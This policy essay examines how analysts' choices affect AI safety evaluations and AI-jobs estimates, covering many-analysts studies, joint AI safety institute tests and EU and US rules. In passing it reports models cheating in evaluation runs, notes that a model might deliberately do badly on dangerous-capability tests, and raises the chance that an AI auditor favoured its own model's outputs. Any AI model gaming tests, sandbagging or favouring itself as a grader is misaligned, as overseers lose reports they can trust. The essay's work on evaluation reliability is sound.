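| Many analysts | The data | How far cleaning, scoring and statistics move the result | Faults in the tasks or the original runs |
| Repeated test | The model and the tasks | Bugs, and the effects of prompts, harness and hosting | Whether the tasks measure the right ability |
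| Separate tests | The model and the question | Whether the answer depends on one team's definition of the ability | Which of many differences caused a disagreement |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are in effect separate tests of GPT-5. The model did much better on GDPval, and seeing why required a close comparison of the two tests' tasks. Agreement between separate tests is stronger evidence than agreement between analysts, because the teams share fewer mistakes.

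### What many-analysts studies have found

Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about which brain regions were active. The share answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the hypotheses, according to the commentary *The Failure of Blobology*. On five of the nine, between 22% and 37% said yes, so a reader of only one team's paper would have had a fair chance of getting the minority answer. *The Failure of Blobology* attributes some of the disagreement to the yes-or-no format, since two teams with nearly the same result can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

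Menkveld and colleagues measured nonstandard errors across 164 finance teams and found that they were smaller for work that was easier to reproduce or that reviewers rated more highly. Rounds of feedback also reduced the errors, by 47% in total according to Gao and Xiao. The participants underestimated how much their results would differ, which suggests that asking others how they would analyse the data is more reliable than guessing.

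Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tried to find out why teams get different results from the same question. They had 146 teams estimate how a US immigration programme affected eligible people's chance of working full-time. The programme lets some people who arrived as children work legally. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

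| What the organisers fixed | Median estimate | Interquartile range | Middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and data source | 3.0 points | 3.7 points | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| Also the groups to compare | 3.2 points | 4.3 points | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| Also the data cleaning | 5.0 points | 2.7 points | 17,379 to 17,382 |

Fixing the comparison groups didn't narrow the estimates, partly because some teams didn't follow the instructions. The estimates moved closer together only when every team received the same cleaned data, and that fall in variance was not statistically significant. The paper's headline ranges, which give more weight to precise estimates, are 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 points. Huntington-Klein and Portner had not pre-registered that weighting, but the pattern is the same without it.

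The median also rose, from 3.2 to 5.0 points, when the organisers cleaned the data for every team. Any mistake they made in cleaning it would have affected all the teams' results. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of data cleaning is deciding which runs crashed, which answers the software can read and which attempts were cheating. A many-analysts study that starts from a finished table of passes and failures leaves out these choices, which may matter most.

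Neither experience nor peer review had a detectable effect on the estimates. But the peer-review result is weak evidence, because revision was optional and most teams didn't revise.

In ecology, 174 teams analysed one or both of two unpublished data sets. The first was used to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. The average of 141 usable estimates was clearly negative, though individual estimates ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. The second was used to test whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average of 85 estimates was close to zero, and about a third of them were significant in one direction or the other. Reviewers' ratings of the methods did not predict which estimates would be far from the average.

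### The objection about ambiguous questions

Organisers who want to demonstrate disagreement may choose questions that invite it. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it. Engzell, a critic, called for the hypothesis to be specified more carefully. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that this matters, but answered that social scientists commonly start with a hypothesis like this one and some data that seem suitable.

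Aczel and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by sampling published studies instead of picking a contentious question. They took 100 studies from 2009 to 2018 and asked at least five analysts to re-examine one claim from each, which produced 504 reanalyses by 457 people. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes matched less often, with 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

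All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every reanalysis of every claim had a 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, five analysts would all reach it only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The disagreement was therefore concentrated in some of the claims. Reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often than reanalyses of observational data. A benchmark run resembles an experiment, and a study of AI and jobs is usually observational, so multi-team projects may find more disagreement about AI's effect on jobs than about benchmark results.

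These figures probably overstate agreement somewhat, because Aczel and colleagues left out claims too vague to match to a single test and papers whose results nobody could reproduce, and the analysts had the original paper in front of them. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new, which would have lowered agreement. The best-known projects seem to show more disagreement than is typical, but a one-in-four chance of a different conclusion is still substantial. Agreement was fairly good in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a method that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of its 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the whole group.

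In AI evaluations, the ambiguity of the question is often part of the problem. If five competent teams interpret "able to help a novice make a weapon" in five ways, a policy that relies on the phrase needs a better definition of it.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

The closest thing to multi-team replication in AI is a series of exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results on two public benchmarks.

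| Institute | School maths (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results were more than five points apart. They shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how the software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction. Most of the gap was due to a malfunction, which statistical analysis of one institute's scores would not have revealed.

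On reading comprehension, the American institute's score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, although each reported a margin of error of only 0.3 or 0.4 points. The gap came from defensible choices. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American one spent extra time optimising its instructions and had the model reason before answering. Its score is the better measure of what the model can do, but the British score may better reflect what a user gets from asking a plain question.

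A second exercise, described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), compared tests across languages and compared AI graders with human ones. The third, on AI agents, had nine participants. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the other institutes helped translate the 156 tasks and grade the results. This part was closer to a study of graders than to nine independent tests. Depending on the language, one LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. People also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

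The British, European and Australian members ran the cybersecurity part, using two models and two sets of hacking challenges. They checked that their basic set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and a higher temperature lowered only one model's score. Doubling that model's token budget hardly improved its score, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark.

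This is evidence that many choices are harmless, at least for those models. But both models solved very little of the harder benchmark, so any effect of changing the settings would have been hard to detect there. The same settings could matter when testing a stronger model on longer tasks.

Two evaluators also sometimes test the same model without coordinating. Epoch AI's runs of GPQA mostly matched developers' published scores. Such comparisons take few resources, but they rarely show why scores differ unless both sides release their logs.

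### AI agents as analysts

AI agents could make many-analysts studies routine, since they can write and run a whole analysis without help. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models. The agents worked on the football data, METR's first trial of software developers, and US election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold more consistent political views. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so different definitions of the effect can't explain the spread in their estimates. On the election data, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed a check by an AI auditor.

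Each agent also received one of five personas. Some instructions were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for supporting results. The strongest version told it to do so by p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas on the election data, and by 66 points on METR's trial.

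These gaps show what a determined user can get from an agent, not how much ordinary users' results would differ. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest persona and 21% of those with the sceptical one, and excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models, and it rejected a smaller share of Sonnet's runs than of any other model's. Sonnet may have done better work, but a human check of a sample would have helped to rule out favouritism.

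Agents differ even without such instructions. Gao and Xiao gave their 150 agents no personas and asked, among other things, whether daily trading in a stock-market fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Ninety agents measured trading in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 5% a year. Agents who used the same measure agreed almost exactly. Agents also agreed closely on the quoted spread, a measure of trading costs that the instructions defined precisely. Their choice of statistic also varied with the model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one statistic, and every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used another.

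Written criticism from other agents did not reduce the spread. Showing every agent the five highest-rated reports made many estimates converge, but often because agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, where the five reports disagreed, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars.

### Whether agents can replace human teams

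*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, because it gave 158 runs of GPT-5.2 the same questions and data that Menkveld's 164 human teams had analysed. The table shows the estimated yearly change in percent.

| Question | Human median | AI median | Human interquartile range | AI interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
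| Trading costs, all traders | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Trading costs, clients | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI results are generally less dispersed than human results. This is true for five of the six questions when comparing the middle 80% of estimates, but for only three when comparing the middle half, as the table does. Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among agents could serve as a lower bound on the spread among people, since human researchers also differ in training and incentives. The question about market orders is a clear counterexample, because the agents' range was five times the human range.

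The agents also did not use some methods that people use. In Menkveld's study, 58% of human teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next, but none of Gao and Xiao's agents did. The agents may be right to avoid this method, because it can give an average increase when nothing has changed overall. If a quantity falls from 100 to 50 and returns to 100, the changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25%. But a study that uses only agents would not show how much of the published literature relies on this method.

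Running more copies of the same model does little to solve the problem. Suppose the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ. The average of K analysts is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, then 150 agents are equivalent to about two independent analysts. Five human teams with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to nearly three. These correlations are only illustrations, but whatever the correlation, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Using models from several developers should help, though they were trained on many of the same texts.

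Agents are therefore good for finding ambiguities in a question before human teams start work. If half of them count dollars and half count shares, the organisers can quickly fix the wording. Agents can also check how completely a report describes its method. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's written specification from the football study, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. Agents are less suitable as the only outside opinion on a safety verdict, especially if they run on the model under evaluation or the developer writes their instructions.

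### Running a multi-team project

The right number of teams depends on what the organisers want to learn. If a fifth of competent analysts would use a particular approach, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five independent teams will use it, and it takes 14 teams to bring that chance below 5%. Two or three teams are often enough to expose a software bug, as in the maths test. Five can show that a conclusion is fragile, but measuring the spread of results with any precision takes dozens.

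Organisers have to make sure that the teams work independently. During a trial run, Gao and Xiao noticed that agents could read each other's reports, so they isolated the agents for the real experiment. Human teams should likewise submit their code and first results before they see anyone else's. After that they should share everything, because they can't trace a disagreement without each other's logs. The organisers should keep the first results even if the teams later revise them, since teams may converge because they were persuaded or wanted to fit in, as well as because they corrected mistakes.

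Confidential data make this harder but not impossible. Huang and colleagues could not send the exchange's trading records to an outside model, so they sent only a description of the data, had the model write code, and ran it on their own computers. An AI developer could do the same for outside analysts who want to rescore private transcripts. But analysts who never see the transcripts can't notice cheating or a broken task. If even this arrangement is too risky, Aczel and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis by the team that holds the data.

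Human analysts are expensive and often drop out. Huntington-Klein and Portner offered $2,000 to each participant who finished, or about $290,000 in total, and roughly half of those eligible never completed the work. Gao and Xiao's agents cost about $10 each. In AI evaluations, the main cost is often rerunning the model, so having five teams rescore one set of stored outputs is much cheaper than having them rerun a long agentic test.

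When the answers disagree, averaging them immediately is usually a mistake. The first three scores on the maths test average 93.7%, but that figure includes the effect of Singapore's parsing problem. Gao and Xiao's estimates of trading volume average about +2% a year, which is the trend in neither dollar volume nor share volume. The teams should first correct errors and then separate answers to different questions.

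Averaging can make sense for the estimates that remain, but the usual formula for combining studies assumes that each study has its own data. Teams that share data also share its sampling error, so the formula makes the combined result look too precise. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* addresses this problem using results from 55 of the 70 brain-imaging teams, though it treats every team's method as correct. Aczel and colleagues caution against using the same rule to combine results in every case. Publishing every estimate, with the median and range for each question, lets readers apply their own rule.

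Majority votes are a particularly poor way to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. If two teams out of five get a model to complete a dangerous task, the other three may have used weaker prompts or smaller budgets. The useful next step is for those three to repeat the test with the successful teams' set-up. If they succeed too, the model has the ability. If they fail, the teams can look for a scoring error, undetected cheating or a lucky run.

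## What to require of safety-relevant evaluations

Outside teams can repeat a safety test only if the developer gives them enough time and access. The EU and California already regulate how developers of the most advanced models assess catastrophic risk, and the US Congress is considering several bills. The rules cover thresholds, reports and outside testers in some detail, but contain much less about the choices that lead from raw results to a verdict.

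### What the rules require now

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Company policies, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the analysis in advance | Criteria for acceptable risk, but no analysis plan | A description of thresholds, but no analysis plan | Thresholds in 9 of 12 policies |
| Report alternative analyses | Optional | Not required | Not a common element |
| State assumptions | In part | Not required | Not a common element |
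| Have outsiders reproduce results | Outside testing usually required, reproduction optional | Only the extent of outside involvement | Some form of oversight in all 12 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has to define measurable risk tiers, justify them in a written framework and confirm that framework at least two weeks before release. The framework sets the boundaries between tiers, but not how the developer will score runs or fit a curve, so the developer can still choose those methods after seeing the results.

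The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples from each evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five is few enough that frequent cheating could go unseen. If a model cheats in 14.1% of runs, as GPT-5.4 did in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, five random runs will include no cheating 47% of the time (0.859⁵).

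The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to a multiverse analysis in its glossary, which suggests "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions" as one way to show that a result is sound. Developers can choose other ways. Reproduction by outsiders is also optional, and the Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. An outsider could therefore confirm a score exactly even if another defensible scoring rule would have reversed the verdict.

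The Code requires developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and to describe the conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. They must also keep justifications for their choice of methods, in case the AI Office asks for them.

California's SB 53 requires less, and a committee analysis for the state Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish a framework and then "summaries" of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could move a threshold after seeing a result and justify the change later.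 The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reports only its most favourable defensible specification could probably rely on that exemption.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Seven policies cover elicitation and nine cover when to run evaluations. METR's list of nine common elements includes neither an analysis plan nor the reporting of alternatives. At least one company, Anthropic, has revised its policy since then.

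The three main bills in Congress would each create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. Their comparison mentions no duty to register an analysis or report alternative analyses, but a regulator that sets safety standards could add such a duty. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking for comments on its text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The White House is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, who will have to decide what to ask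 for.

### The debate over mandatory standards

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". Their letter doesn't cover how auditors should analyse results.

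Researchers such as Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues have written templates for registering an analysis plan. The best argument for making registration compulsory is that a voluntary scheme will miss the developers who most need it, since a company that wants to choose its scoring rule after seeing the results has no reason to sign up. But medical journals let most unannounced changes of outcome through even when a registered plan was available, so a mandate would achieve little unless someone compared each plan with the final report. Making these comparisons is feasible for frontier AI because there are few developers to check. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15.

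Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, they list three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous task.
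- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

They list seven more assumptions for forecasts of future models, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability does. They argue that regulators should stop development if a developer can't justify its assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart also think that many of these assumptions can't be justified today, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. Such a model might find a route to harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Applied literally, their rule would therefore stop much of the work on frontier models. That fits their view of the risk, but it goes much further than disclosure. A regulator could adopt the list and the expert review without the automatic halt.

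A list of assumptions is also more useful with numbers attached, as when METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three treatments of cheating.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside testers more access and describes three levels of it. At the lowest, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. At the highest, they have full access and can retrain the model. More access should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because testers can tell a refusal or a broken test from a real lack of ability.

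Testers also need time. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more access, a tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure review rooms, all of which have precedents in other industries. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already allow outside tests voluntarily. This is weak evidence, because those companies mostly allow the limited access that Charnock and colleagues criticise.

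The main objections to fixed procedures concern delay, box-ticking and secrecy. An evaluator who notices something alarming three days before a release should investigate it rather than spend the time amending a plan. A good rule would therefore apply only to the analysis behind the verdict and leave evaluators free to explore. It could also let them depart from the plan at any time to report a danger, but require an outside reviewer to approve any change that lowers the estimated risk.

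In a policy quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. Evaluation methods go out of date quickly. If a law passed in 2025 had required METR's time-horizon tasks, it would have locked in a test that could no longer measure the best models by the following spring. A law that requires developers to disclose and justify their choices is safer than one that prescribes those choices. Box-ticking would still be hard to prevent, because developers could fill their disclosures with boilerplate, so someone with expertise has to read them.

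The objection about secrecy is right for some details. A public plan for testing biological weapons skills could show an attacker which steps experts consider hardest, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should withhold such information. But the analyst's choices are seldom dangerous to publish. The rule for handling cheating, the number of attempts or the shape of a curve would not reveal how to make a weapon. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety or trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A regulator could go further and ask to see everything, so that commercial secrecy would limit only what the public learns.

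### The median or the worst defensible specification

If a developer reports several specifications and their results differ, someone has to decide which result counts. Suppose a policy calls for extra safeguards when a model's time horizon is above 40 hours, and five defensible specifications give 22, 27, 31, 35 and 58 hours. A rule based on the median, 31 hours, would let the developer release the model without the safeguards, while a rule based on the highest estimate, 58 hours, would require them.

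The better rule depends on the costs. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, including the delay, and prevent all the harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them causes $2 billion of harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are the cheaper option when:

*p* × $2 billion > $50 million, or *p* > 2.5%

Suppose independent experts examine the 58-hour specification and estimate *p* at 10%, since the share of specifications above the threshold can't be used as that probability. Releasing the model without safeguards then has an expected cost of $200 million, four times the cost of the safeguards. If the harm were only $300 million, the expected cost would be $30 million, and following the median rule would be cheaper than paying for the safeguards.

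Further testing may be better than either. Suppose closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks costs $5 million and shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer then has only a 10% chance of needing the safeguards, so the total expected cost is $10 million ($5 million + 10% × $50 million).

The rule also affects whether the developer does that testing. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the developer expected to pay for 2% of that harm, its expected loss from releasing the model immediately would be $4 million, less than the cost of the rerun. It would therefore release the model without the rerun under the median rule. The worst-case rule requires it to pay for safeguards or show that they aren't needed, which makes the rerun its cheapest option. Liability would also strengthen the incentive to test. The SAFE AI Act would make developers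 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, although that may not cover deliberate misuse by a customer.

A serious flaw in the worst-case rule is that adding a specification can raise the worst result but never lower it. If each specification had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, running 12 instead of one would increase a developer's risk of a false alarm from 5% to 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Specifications that share data aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but developers would still have reason to run fewer of them and to put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. Developers can also game the median rule by adding near-copies of a favourable analysis. False alarms can harm security as well as business, because a delayed model might have helped defenders find security flaws.

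For severe dangers, the worst defensible specification is still the better default, provided that people outside the developer approve the list of specifications before the test and the rules set a minimum elicitation effort. The developer should be able to rebut an alarming result by finding a fault in the analysis or running a better test, but not by showing that most other specifications give less alarming results. This approach would also help to define the "safety margin" that the EU Code requires for problems such as poor elicitation, since the Code doesn't specify its size. A reasonable minimum would be the gap between the main estimate and the worst defensible one, which is 27 hours in this example if the median is the main estimate.

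### Which practice fits which decision

The times in the table are rough estimates, and the costs come from the projects described in earlier sections.

| | Registered plan | Specification curve | Multi-team replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One or two weeks for the first plan, hours for an amendment | Minutes to days with stored outputs, weeks with new runs | Days for one extra team, months for a large project |
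| Cost | Staff time | Very little with stored outputs, up to $12,000 per new run of a long benchmark | About $10 per AI agent or $2,000 per human analyst, plus any new runs |
| Access needed | None beyond the test itself | Results for every attempt, and transcripts for rescoring | Stored outputs or the model itself |
| Failure it prevents | Choosing the rule after seeing the result | Hiding how much the result depends on one choice | Relying on one team's mistakes and blind spots |
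| Failure it leaves | A bad rule chosen in advance | Options that nobody listed | Mistakes that all the teams share |

When a release decision is due in days, an evaluator can amend a standing plan and run a specification curve on stored outputs. A full multi-team project would take too long, but a second team can rescore the same outputs or rerun a small sample. The EU Code also allows some extra time after the release. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. That is enough time for a more thorough specification curve, but if the curve revealed a problem, the developer would have to restrict a model already in use.

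A yearly risk report leaves time for all three practices. Both the EU Code and SB 53 already require developers to review their frameworks every year. A regulator could pick the verdict that came closest to a threshold and have several teams redo the assessment behind it. Their findings would come too late for that release but would show how accurate the developer's assessments tend to be. The EU Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what a safety margin should take into account.

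Estimates of AI's effect on jobs or growth need different treatment. The analysis rarely contains anything dangerous to publish and usually has no urgent deadline. A specification curve should come first, because recalculating a formula like Acemoglu's with other inputs takes seconds. Registration helps less if the analyst has already seen the data, but it would work well for next year's employment records. A worst-case rule makes little sense here, because the more harmful error differs from one reader to another. A finance ministry may borrow too much if it relies on too high a growth estimate, while a labour ministry may prepare too little if it relies on too low an estimate of job losses. Both need the full range of estimates and the choices behind it. There is no good reason to impose these practices on every economist by law, but a government could require a specification curve for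 any estimate it uses in a budget.

### Cheaper steps

Some steps take so little work that regulators could require them for every safety verdict. The most useful is releasing item-level results, with one row for each attempt at each task. Each row would give a task code, the task's estimated length, the outcome, the computing budget used and whether the evaluator suspected cheating. An outsider could then recalculate the result under other rules without seeing the tasks. Results on biological or cyber tasks might still show which dangerous skills a model has, so those files should go only to the regulator and approved auditors.

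Evaluators can also report the two or three choices that most affect the result, with the result under each alternative. For an agentic test, good candidates are the treatment of cheating, the computing budget and the choice of tasks. The evaluator may already have these figures from ordinary checks. A short list can miss choices that matter only in combination. The evaluator also decides what goes on the list, but outsiders with the item-level file can check whether it leaves out a scoring or task choice that matters more.

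The report should also identify who made each of those choices and state whether they had seen the results, so that readers know which choices to examine first. A job title is enough, because naming a junior employee could expose them to personal attacks. For example, a report could state that the head of evaluations decided on 3 June, two days after seeing the scores, to count cheating as failure. The EU Code suggests that the executive who monitors a company's risk management should not also run research or product development, and the same separation would be sensible for whoever picks the scoring rule.
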